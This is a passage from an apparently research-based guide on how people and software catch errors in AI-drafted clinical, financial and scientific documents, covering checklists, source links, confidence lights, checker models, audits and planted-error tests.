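In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of them did so. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* shows that checking the right item isn't enough. The double check caught none of the 29 errors that had not yet reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the error.

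*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People reviewed the cases one legal requirement at a time, some of them with an AI recommendation for each requirement. Those with recommendations accepted some wrong ones but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the correct recommendations helped more than the wrong ones hurt. The study compared people with and without AI, and both groups reviewed one requirement at a time, so it can't show how much of the success came from splitting up the review.

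A checklist that asks for a value instead of a tick should be harder to complete without doing the work. Hiding the draft's figure until the reviewer has entered the one from the source is better still, because it makes the entry an independent check. Reviewers tend to skip items on long lists, so four figures that they look up are probably better than 20 that they tick. They still have to look for omissions in the draft separately, because a checklist only covers problems that someone thought to put on it.

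### Links from each claim to its source

A source link lets the reviewer compare a claim with the passage it came from without searching the whole document. The experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* shows that how well reviewers judge AI answers depends heavily on what they are given. In it, 162 members of the public judged AI answers about three articles on threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

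| Material the person could use | Average time per answer | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| An AI explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates based on the reported averages. With the whole article, people judged 85.7% of the answers correctly and accepted 71.5%. Both figures include the correct answers that people accepted, but the first also includes the errors they caught and the second the errors they missed. The 14.2-point difference is therefore the errors caught minus the errors missed, or 30% × (1 − 2 × miss rate), which gives a miss rate of about 26%.

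The explanations more than doubled the miss rate, but overall accuracy fell only from 85.7% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. People with explanations rejected very few correct answers, which offset most of the extra misses in overall accuracy. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy might well have chosen the explanations because people reviewed fastest with them.

The explanations in this experiment were unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it was given. An explanation that argued both sides might do less harm. The passages worked better, though the whole article may still be safer for complex answers.

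Links to sources help only if people open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which participants rarely clicked on source links, and notes that unopened links can still make an answer seem more credible. It's therefore safer to print the source passage beside the claim, as the hospital in Chiba did with laboratory results.

Highlighting can speed people up without making them good at finding errors. In *HoT* (2025), a model marked the facts in a question that supported each part of its answer. People checked these answers nearly 25% faster than unmarked ones, but when the answer was wrong, they noticed only 55% of the time. The model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights, so a wrong answer came with highlights that seemed to support it. Ordinary software that searches the source for the exact figure would avoid that problem, though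 it could still highlight the right number in the wrong column.

According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. The same test is useful for source links, because a link saves very little effort if a reviewer has to read three pages to confirm one sentence.

### Marking doubtful passages

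Software can also direct reviewers' attention by marking the statements most likely to be wrong, with mixed results so far. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, highlighting did not significantly change how often people followed wrong AI suggestions, while written reasoning from the AI made them follow wrong suggestions more often. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In the meal experiment, adding a line stating the AI's confidence did not significantly improve on the explanation alone.

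The best evidence for warnings comes from medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted by Qazi and colleagues in June 2026, reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians. All had training in using AI, which the group's earlier trial had shown to be incomplete protection. Each physician worked through six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

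Half the design was the same for everyone: the same cases, the same recommendations and one supervised session of about 75 minutes. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
- A numerical rating of the recommendation for that case, with a red, orange or green light.

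Three models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average determined the color of the light. According to the trial's registration, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was rating advice that it had also generated. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

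Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the physicians' reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain for almost no extra work. In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' performance by 14 points, so the cues may recover about half of the loss, although the two trials used different models and participants. But the confidence interval is wide, and the true gain could be too small to matter.

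The score also combines the three flawed cases with the three others, so it isn't a miss rate. If the cues helped only on the flawed cases, the gain on those was about 15 points. But some of the overall gain may have come from the other three, where a reassuring light could have persuaded physicians to accept good advice. The same group got both cues, so the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light.

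Real errors may be harder for the rating models to spot. The researchers altered the advice on purpose, so the models were judging mistakes they had not made. When GPT-5.1 makes a mistake of its own, the same gap in its knowledge may lead it to rate the mistaken advice highly.

Averaging the models' confidence can also hide a warning. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. If two models are 100% confident and the third is 75% confident, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. It would turn red only if the third model's confidence fell below 70%. A reviewer would probably learn more from seeing that one model was much less confident than the others.

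### When the light is green and wrong

A green light on wrong advice can be worse than no light, because it gives the reviewer a reason to stop checking. The trial was registered with a plan to compare the effect across colors, but the published abstract gives only the overall gain. It doesn't show whether a green light was ever wrong in the six cases or, if so, how physicians behaved.

Interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest why it could go badly. The researchers asked eight people who used AI what a confidence label meant to them. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched the source. One took a "very confident" label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A reviewer who thinks like this will skip the chart whenever the light is green. People in the electronic prescribing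 experiment described earlier similarly overlooked errors when the software gave no alert.

The danger may be smaller on average than the interviews suggest. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence and source labels had only small effects on how people perceived an answer, and that people were skeptical of medical answers whatever the label. But the researchers measured only people's impressions, so they don't know whether anyone would have checked the answers.

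How many errors reviewers miss depends a lot on what they do when the light is green. Suppose there are 100 errors, and reviewers without a light miss 30 of them. The light is red or orange for 60 of the errors and green for the other 40. The warnings halve the miss rate for those 60 errors, from 30% to 15%, so reviewers miss 9 of them.

| Miss rate under a green light | Missed under red or orange | Missed under green | Total missed |
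| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, as before | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 52.5% | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 80% | 9 | 32 | 41 |

If reviewers check green items as carefully as before, the light prevents 9 misses. If they miss more than about half of the errors under green, it does more harm than good. An average gain in a trial doesn't show which will happen in a particular clinic, because the share of errors under green and the reviewers' habits may differ there.

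The simplest protection is to require the same check of decisive figures under every color, including green, and to add further checks for red and orange. Changing the green label from "high confidence" to "no warning from the models" would also help, because the new label is more accurate and doesn't imply that anyone opened the chart. Removing green would help less than it seems, since reviewers may treat an unmarked passage the same way as a green one. Planting errors in green passages can show whether reviewers still check them.

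A mistaken green light could also make reviewers trust the warnings less. One interviewee said that a confident wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. A reviewer who reacts that way may ignore the next red light.

### Limits on volume and pace

These designs work only if the reviewer has time to use them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, judging one answer against a whole article took 46 seconds on average. At that rate, checking five figures in a document would take nearly four minutes, and a reviewer could handle about 15 documents an hour, or about 21 if given retrieved passages instead of the whole article, before allowing for corrections or breaks. The participants were members of the public reading short articles, so a clinic should time its own staff on its own charts.

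If the same reviewer gets 40 documents an hour, they have 90 seconds for each, which is enough to check two figures at most. The manager then has to add reviewers, reduce the number of AI drafts or shorten the list of figures to check.

There is little direct evidence on how much a limit reduces the miss rate. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists heavy workloads, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses don't follow double-checking rules. In the meal experiment, a forced 30-second wait did not differ significantly from having people answer first, which suggests that slowing people down can help. But the participants had nothing else to do during the wait, whereas a clinician could use it to open the next message.

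Better working conditions don't always reduce errors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reviewed measures such as the tabards that nurses wear on drug rounds to discourage interruptions. The tabards reduced interruptions but didn't consistently reduce medication errors. Limiting review volume probably won't consistently reduce missed errors either, unless reviewers also have specific figures to check in the time it frees.

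The software's time records can show whether reviewers check the figures. If checking five figures takes nearly four minutes, a reviewer who approves a letter after 20 seconds has not checked them, even if every box is ticked.

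## Checking with software and a second AI model

Software doesn't get tired or skip items, so an organization can have it check every draft and send reviewers the ones most likely to be wrong. Three kinds of tool are available:

- **Fixed rules** are ordinary programs that test sums, units and ranges, or compare a number in the draft with the same field in the chart.
- **A text-only checker** is a model that reads the draft and nothing else.
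- **A source checker** is a model that compares the draft with its source.

The table shows which errors each tool can detect. "Yes" means that the tool has the information it needs to find the error, though it may still miss it.

| Error | Fixed rules | Text-only checker | Source checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items that don't add up to their total | Yes, if someone wrote that rule | Yes | Yes |
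| 68 kg in one line and 86 kg in another | Only if both are in labeled fields | Yes | Yes |
| 86 kg throughout the note, 68 kg in the chart | Only with a rule that reads the chart | No | Yes |
| An invented cash flow figure | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| A dose based on the wrong kind of weight | Only with a rule for that drug | Sometimes, from general knowledge | Sometimes, from general knowledge |
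| A departing customer left out | No | No | Only if it starts from the source |
| A wrong weight in the chart itself | Only if the weight is out of range | No | No |

A source checker that goes through the draft sentence by sentence misses omissions, just as a person does. To find them, it has to first list the important facts in the source.

### How far fixed rules go

The benchmark FinVerBench, which supplied the accounting relationships listed earlier, also measures how well such rules work. Panda took the annual statements of 43 large US companies and made 1,942 copies, each with one wrong figure, usually off by 0.5% to 20%. A program with 15 rules found 52.8% of the errors. It raised no false alarms because Panda had picked rules that held in all the correct statements.

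The program found every mismatch between two statements, such as different net income figures on the income statement and the cash flow statement. But it found only 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of the errors between years. If a rule covered the figure, the program caught a 0.5% error about as reliably as a 20% one, unlike a human reader.

Adding rules did not solve the problem. With 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every correct statement. Some of the added rules worked only if the data showed every part of a total. One required spending on buildings and equipment to equal all the cash used for investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales of investments.

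Rules are therefore best for relationships that hold without exception. A program that multiplies the weight in the chart by the prescribed dose per kilogram would catch the 86 mg enoxaparin dose without any AI. But the program needs the drug, the reason for treatment and the weight in labeled fields, and a dose in the middle of a paragraph must first be extracted correctly.

### Models that read only the text

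The largest test of a text-only checker comes from radiology. A radiology report usually has a findings section that describes the images and an impression that gives the conclusion. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. They looked only for errors that a reader could spot from the text alone, such as a finding missing from the impression, a contradiction between the two sections, "left" instead of "right", or 5 cm instead of 5 mm.

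Two senior radiologists found at least one such error in 4.6% of the reports. A junior radiologist had written each report and a senior one had reviewed it as part of normal work, so a human reviewer had already missed these errors.

Wang and colleagues tried five models on 10,000 of the reports and chose Alibaba's Qwen3, which did better than GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the full set, Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports that contained an error, and 90% of its flags were right. That works out at about 490 false alarms among some 91,000 correct reports, a false alarm rate of around 0.5%. At a second hospital, with 44,839 reports, its balanced accuracy was 0.94. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty reports flagged and the share of correct reports passed.)

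The researchers then gave 300 faulty reports, containing 335 errors, to Qwen3 and to three radiologists with 3, 6 and 10 years of experience. Qwen3 found and correctly categorized 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for the radiologists. Qwen3 took about 6 seconds per report and the radiologists about a minute.

This comparison probably understates how many errors the radiologists noticed, because an error they spotted but put in the wrong one of five categories counted as a miss. Their true miss rates may be lower than the 33–55% measured here. All 300 reports contained an error, so the comparison can't show who raises more false alarms.

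More importantly, neither Qwen3 nor the radiologists saw the images. If an X-ray shows a fracture but both sections of the report say there is none, the text is consistent, so the study counts it as correct. The 4.6% figure therefore excludes misread images, which may well do more harm than most of the errors it includes. Qwen3 was also less reliable on errors that required interpretation. A quarter of its flags for contradictions were wrong, compared with almost none of its flags for slips in units and numbering.

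Other text-only checkers have had mixed results:

- *RadCLARE* describes a much smaller model, trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports. It found 437 of 506 errors in 1,000 reports, and 88.3% of its flags were right.
- In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists examined 200 reports that a specially trained Llama model had flagged. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. The share of correct flags is therefore 50% or 82%, depending on whose judgement counts.
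- Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, report a failure. They tested the two models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt.

### Checkers that flag almost everything

Panda also gave financial statements to LLMs, along with a list of relationships to check. The test set had 43 correct statements and 62 with one planted error. Nine of the 14 model runs flagged 95–100% of the correct statements. Seven of those nine flagged every statement, so their miss rate was zero even though their flags did not help distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones.

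| Checker | Errors found | Correct statements flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 fixed rules | 51.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, errors rounded | 79.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |

The third row is the fairest estimate of Claude Sonnet 4's performance. At first, many planted errors had decimals that gave them away, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the wrong figures to match, the model found 79.0% of them, well above the share the fixed rules found. It still raised no false alarms, but the test included only 43 correct statements, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

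Most of the false alarms came from correct arithmetic. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was other current assets that the simplified statement didn't list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real discrepancies with a harmless explanation like this one, so a calculator would not have prevented them. Panda's prompt may have encouraged them, because it listed simplified sums without saying that some items might be missing. A checker's prompt should say whether the text shows every part of a total.

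A newer model can also be a worse checker. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are newer than Sonnet 4, but both flagged every correct statement. An organization that upgrades its checker therefore has to test it again, on correct documents as well as faulty ones.

### Comparing the draft with its source

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks AI answers about company filings against their sources. The system splits an answer into single claims, looks for the passage or table cell that each claim depends on, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If the claim is a calculated figure, such as a profit margin, the system recomputes it from the values in the table and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding.

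On a test set of 1,200 answers, the system found 90.2% of the claims that the source didn't support, and 92.7% of its flags were right. It did worse when the wrong figure was close to the true one, finding 71.4% on 50 claims with figures within 5% of the truth. With so few claims, the true rate could be from about 58% to 82%.

These near misses can change a decision, as with the debt ratio of 3.9 instead of 4.1 in the earlier loan example. Guo and colleagues caught 89% of them by setting numerical tolerance thresholds, but this raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. Where small errors matter, they recommend that people check every numerical claim.

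Hedged wording such as "approximately" or "may" caused about half of the false alarms. Nearly a third came from restated figures, where a company has corrected an earlier number and both versions are available. These flags can still be useful, because the reviewer should confirm that the draft uses the corrected number.

The label "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the passages the system retrieved. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts asked 1,847 questions and reported 27 errors that the system had missed. More than half were calculated figures whose inputs were outside the retrieved passages. The analysts could only report errors they noticed, so the true number may be higher. The system also checks only the claims in the answer, so it can't detect omissions, such as a departing customer the answer doesn't mention.

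### How much the model and the instructions matter

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewing systems on 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The researchers planted 357 errors in the papers and graded each as subtle, clear or blatant. In one subtle numerical error, the abstract gave a ratio as 0.35 while the body of the paper had 0.34. In a clear one, a "200 times" speedup cut 13 hours to 6 minutes, when the correct figure was 4 minutes. A blatant one divided a whole into shares of 40% and 75%.

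The table gives the average share of errors found, leaving out two systems that found almost nothing. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning.

| Kind of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 54% / 57% | 59% / 70% | 72% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 55% | 40% / 59% | 59% / 64% |
| Claims about cited papers | 9% / 22% | 13% / 31% | 24% / 52% |
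| General | 54% / 71% | 41% / 45% | 69% / 81% |

The systems often missed even blatant errors. They did worst on claims about cited papers, where the evidence lies outside the text. The dip in the last row occurs because the subtle general errors were mostly typos and similar slips, which are easier to spot than a conflict between a paper's methods and its results.

Detection rates varied much more between systems than between severity levels. In astrophysics, the strongest system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors. The researchers built it by combining several models with programs that check calculations. The weakest, a small model trained on human reviews, found 1.1%. In machine learning, the range was from 81.1%, for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, to 1.7%. Three leading models also differed widely when given the same one-sentence prompt. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of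 the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

Instructions mattered almost as much. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence prompt and 61.0% with detailed instructions. It only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers when given the detailed instructions.

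Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical is designed to always download them, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. An organization that wants a checker to open the chart should therefore build that step into the software instead of only giving the checker access.

The newest models probably find more. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test of 15 models on clinical research papers with 14 types of methodological error. The models found 53% to 99% of the errors, while human reviewers found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Part of the test used trials published in 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had memorized the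 papers.

The news report doesn't give a false alarm rate, though, and seven runs in Panda's test found 100% of the errors by flagging everything. Flaws in a trial's design are also a different kind of error from a wrong dose, so a clinic can't assume that a model that scored 99% will catch 99% of the errors in its discharge letters.

### What a flag is worth

Most of a checker's flags can be wrong even if it has good scores. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 AI drafts, 10 of which contain an error, and a checker that finds 90% of the faulty drafts but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 9 faulty drafts and about 50 correct ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

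In general, if *p* is the share of drafts with an error, *d* the share of those that the checker flags and *f* its false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The next table keeps *d* at 90% and varies the other two.

| Drafts with an error, out of 1,000 | False alarm rate | Flags | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 59 | 9 | 15% |
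| 10 | 1% | 19 | 9 | 48% |
| 100 | 5% | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| 10 | 95% | 950 | 9 | 1% |

When errors are rare, lowering the false alarm rate raises the share of flags that are right far more than finding the last few errors does. The formula also shows why a result from one hospital may not hold at another. In the Kunming study, 90% of Qwen3's flags were right when 4.6% of reports had an error. If only 1% of reports had an error and Qwen3 performed equally well, about 65% of its flags would be right.

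Papers use "false positive rate" in two ways. Panda uses it for the share of correct statements that a model flags, which is called the false alarm rate here. Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of flags that are wrong, and report rates below 10% for most systems. By that definition, the clinic's checker would have a rate of 85%, not 5%. An average can also hide large differences between fields. Across the leading systems, 30% of the flags on mathematics were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

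Flags can be useful even if only 15% of them are correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check a draft, checking the 59 flagged drafts takes about two hours and reveals up to 9 errors, or one every 13 minutes. Checking all 1,000 drafts would take 33 hours, and a reviewer who missed a fifth of the errors would find about one every four hours.

The calculation assumes that reviewers take each flag seriously. After many false alarms they may not, just as the nurses overrode most infusion pump alerts. If reviewers dismiss a third of the correct flags, the clinic catches 6 errors instead of 9. Guo and colleagues saw no rise in overrides during their trial, but it lasted only four weeks, and most of their system's flags were correct in testing.

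Reviewers can dismiss a flag faster when it shows the evidence. The analysts in that trial most valued explanations that set the figure in the filing beside the conflicting figure in the answer. References to the exact table cell let them confirm a claim in seconds. If a flag is labeled only "possible error", the reviewer has to go back through the whole document.

One of the 941 drafts that the checker passed is faulty, so someone still has to check the decisive figures in those drafts too, as with the green light described earlier.

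### Does a checker share the writer's blind spots?

Models from the same company probably learn from similar data, so a gap in knowledge that led one to write an error could keep another from noticing it. This is a good reason to prefer a checker from a different company, but the evidence is indirect and mixed.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tested whether AI judges favor models from their own company. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether each AI review had found the planted errors. On average, judges gave reviews by their own company's models slightly less credit than the other judges did, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This is mildly reassuring about the test of the newest models, where Claude Opus 5 was one of the two judges and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. But a judge that shows no favoritism may still overlook the same errors as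 the model whose work it checks.

The checker in the FinGround tests was a small Llama model trained on GPT-4o's judgements. It found 90.2% of the errors in text by GPT-4o, 86.8% in text by a larger Llama model and 85.2% in text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude is larger than chance would explain, so the checker seemed, if anything, better at finding errors in GPT-4o's text.

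Knowing which company made a model also doesn't reliably predict how it behaves as a checker. In Panda's test, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the correct statements, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them. Seven runs with models from four companies gave identical answers because they flagged every statement. This shows a shared tendency to raise false alarms, but not whether those models would miss the same errors.

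Two checkers that share a model can still miss different errors. Skepthical uses Claude Opus 4.7 as one of its models, and Claude Code ran on the same model. The correlation between the astrophysics errors they found was only 0.27, and it was close to zero for errors in numbers and citations. Alone, they missed 29% and 39% of the errors. By the joint miss formula given earlier, about 17% of the errors would get past both. Anyone using both would also have to deal with false alarms from each.

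The planted errors also allow a rough check of whether models are worse at finding errors written by their own family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the errors for the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those for the machine learning papers. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate was 8 percentage points below GPT-5.5's on Claude's errors and 9 points below on Gemini's, so Claude was no worse, relative to GPT-5.5, at finding errors from its own family. Gemini was 24 points behind GPT-5.5 on Claude's errors and 30 points behind on its own. The larger gap might reflect a small blind spot or just a difference between the two fields.

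However, a model planted these errors on request, so related models may find them more easily than natural, unintended errors. A direct test would have the same checkers look for natural errors in drafts by models from their own family and from other families.

A model from a different company may still miss an omission, as the study of cancer papers suggested. A reviewer can sometimes find an error without a second model by asking the model that wrote the draft a narrow question.

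If two checkers are about equally good, it makes sense to pick the one from a different company than the model that wrote the draft. Otherwise, the better checker is usually the safer choice. With the one-sentence prompt in astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini would be the better checker of GPT-written drafts only if a shared blind spot made GPT-5.5 miss about four fifths of the errors it otherwise finds.

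The information a checker is given matters even more than who made the checker. Two models from different companies will both accept a weight of 86 kg if they are given only the enoxaparin note, but a simple rule that compares the weight with the chart will flag the mismatch.

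## Measuring what the review misses and correcting what got through

A signature shows that somebody approved a document, not that they checked it. In the dictation study, Zhou and colleagues recorded how long physicians took to sign a note after it was returned to them. The median was about 23 hours, with a range of 0 minutes to 146 days. Zero minutes leaves no time to read the note, but a long delay may only mean that the note sat in a queue.

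Counts of edits may not show how carefully people review AI drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians at UC Davis Health used an AI scribe. In the 960 notes with edit data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. One physician changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, but this difference may reflect taste in wording more than care. The physicians also rated 356 drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them, so many of the unedited notes may have needed no edits.

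Suppose a patient's chart gives a weight of 68 kg. The table shows what an edit count records in four cases.

| AI draft | Signed note | What happened | Edit count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86 kg | 68 kg | The reviewer caught an error | One edit |
| 68 kg | 86 kg | The reviewer introduced an error | One edit |
| 86 kg | 86 kg | The reviewer missed an error | No edits |
| 68 kg | 68 kg | The draft was right | No edits |

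The count is the same whether a reviewer catches an error or introduces one, and whether the reviewer misses an error or the draft was correct. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the chart.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes. The most common edits concerned tests and orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and medications (27.3%). One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". But the researchers had no recordings of the visits, so they could not tell whether the final notes were correct.

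Taylor and colleagues suggest watching edit counts over time, because a rise in unedited notes can be an early sign that reviewers are less vigilant. A better model would cause the same rise, so the rise is a reason to do an audit but can't replace one.

### Comparing the draft, the signed version and the source

An audit that measures the miss rate needs three things for each document: the AI draft, the signed version and the source. It has four steps:

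1. Draw a random sample of signed documents. A sample of complaints would contain too many errors.
2. Have someone who did not review the documents list the errors in each draft, including omissions, by working from the source.
3. Look up each of those errors in the signed version and mark it as corrected or still there.
4. Look for errors in the signed version that the draft did not contain.

Suppose the drafts of 200 discharge letters contain 50 errors. Reviewers correct 35, miss 15 and add 3 of their own. The miss rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%, and the signed letters contain 18 errors.

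The organization has to plan to keep the AI draft and the recording, because the audit is impossible if the software overwrites or deletes them. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* used transcripts, AI notes and final entries from an Australian hospital to estimate how much time the tool saved. The same records could have supported an audit of errors.

The source also has to be reliable. Zhou and colleagues replayed each recording at different speeds and consulted the patient's medication list when an order was partly inaudible. In their study, medication errors fell from 15 to 6 between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, but all 15 errors about physical examinations and all 3 about laboratory tests remained. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the physicians checked drugs more carefully than findings. An audit should report each kind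 of error separately, because an overall miss rate would hide such a difference.

### Keeping the definition of an error fixed

An audit's result also depends heavily on what the auditors count as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial AI scribes write 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. Claude Opus 5 proposed thousands of possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute those. Only 618 survived, but 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. For example, some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination.

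The researchers then rechecked about a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction and changed nothing else. The share of possible errors that the reviewing model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The strict standard probably counts too few, because a physician on the research team looked at nine possible errors that it had excluded and considered all nine genuine. (No clinician had signed these notes, so the figures describe drafts and not the results of a review.)

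If a hospital's error rate falls from 30% to 20% between two audits, the reviewers may have improved or the auditors may have become more lenient. To tell which, the hospital can write down its definition of an error, with examples, and include some documents from the previous audit in each new audit. If the auditors find a different number of errors in the old documents, their standard has shifted.

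### Planting errors

An audit can only count the errors that the auditors find. With planted errors, the organization knows how many there are and where.

Planted errors are best modeled on real errors that an earlier audit found in statements that affect a decision. The set should include errors that reviewers can catch only by checking the chart, errors that take expertise to spot, and omissions. If the planted error is a wrong patient's weight, the draft should use that weight throughout and give a dose calculated from it. Otherwise, the test will measure only whether reviewers notice contradictions. Some drafts should contain no planted error, so that the test can measure false alarms and reviewers don't expect an error every time.

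The safest method is to plant errors in copies of closed cases, on a training system that can't send messages, place orders or write to a patient's record. But reviewers know it is a test and may take more care than usual. Planting errors in the normal queue is more realistic, but the software has to block signing and sending, reveal the error as soon as the reviewer finishes, and restore the correct draft. A second person should then confirm that every planted error is gone. A hospital whose software can't do this should use only copies, because a wrong dose left in a real record could harm a patient.

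Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors. The catch rate is 65% and the miss rate 35%, but 40 errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 78%. If 1% of 10,000 drafts contain an error, the formula for errors released then gives a range of 22 to 50 errors. If reviewers caught 260 of 400 planted errors instead, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to about 60% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers did most of the checking, because one careless person can miss many errors.

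The result should also give the catch rate for each kind of error:

| Kind of planted error | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure that contradicts the chart | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Missing caveat | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| All | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50% to 78% |

In this example, the manager should work on how reviewers look for omissions, a need they would miss if they saw only the overall figure of 65%. A single reviewer usually sees too few planted errors to be judged on the results. If each person sees five, the difference between catching three and four means very little.

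### The precedent in airport screening

For years, airports have tested screeners with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real bag. Screeners get feedback after they respond. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the false threats. That may overstate how well they would find real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray to have such problems, compared with 8% of the images of bags. Similarly, if a dose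 planted in a document were in a different font, a reviewer could spot it without checking whether the dose was correct.

It also matters who runs the tests. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, also tested its staff with role players. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016) is US Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. It reports that an independent contractor's tests indicated that the TSA's own results probably overstated screeners' performance. Some airports had also failed to report required test data between 2009 and 2014, and GAO (2016) recommended that the TSA collect complete results for the false threat images. A hospital should therefore have someone outside the department run its tests, and should treat a department's failure to report results as a problem.

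Planted targets may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens full of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, they found 68.0% of the real targets in normal conditions and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in screens with planted targets and gave feedback on them. False alarms did not increase significantly.

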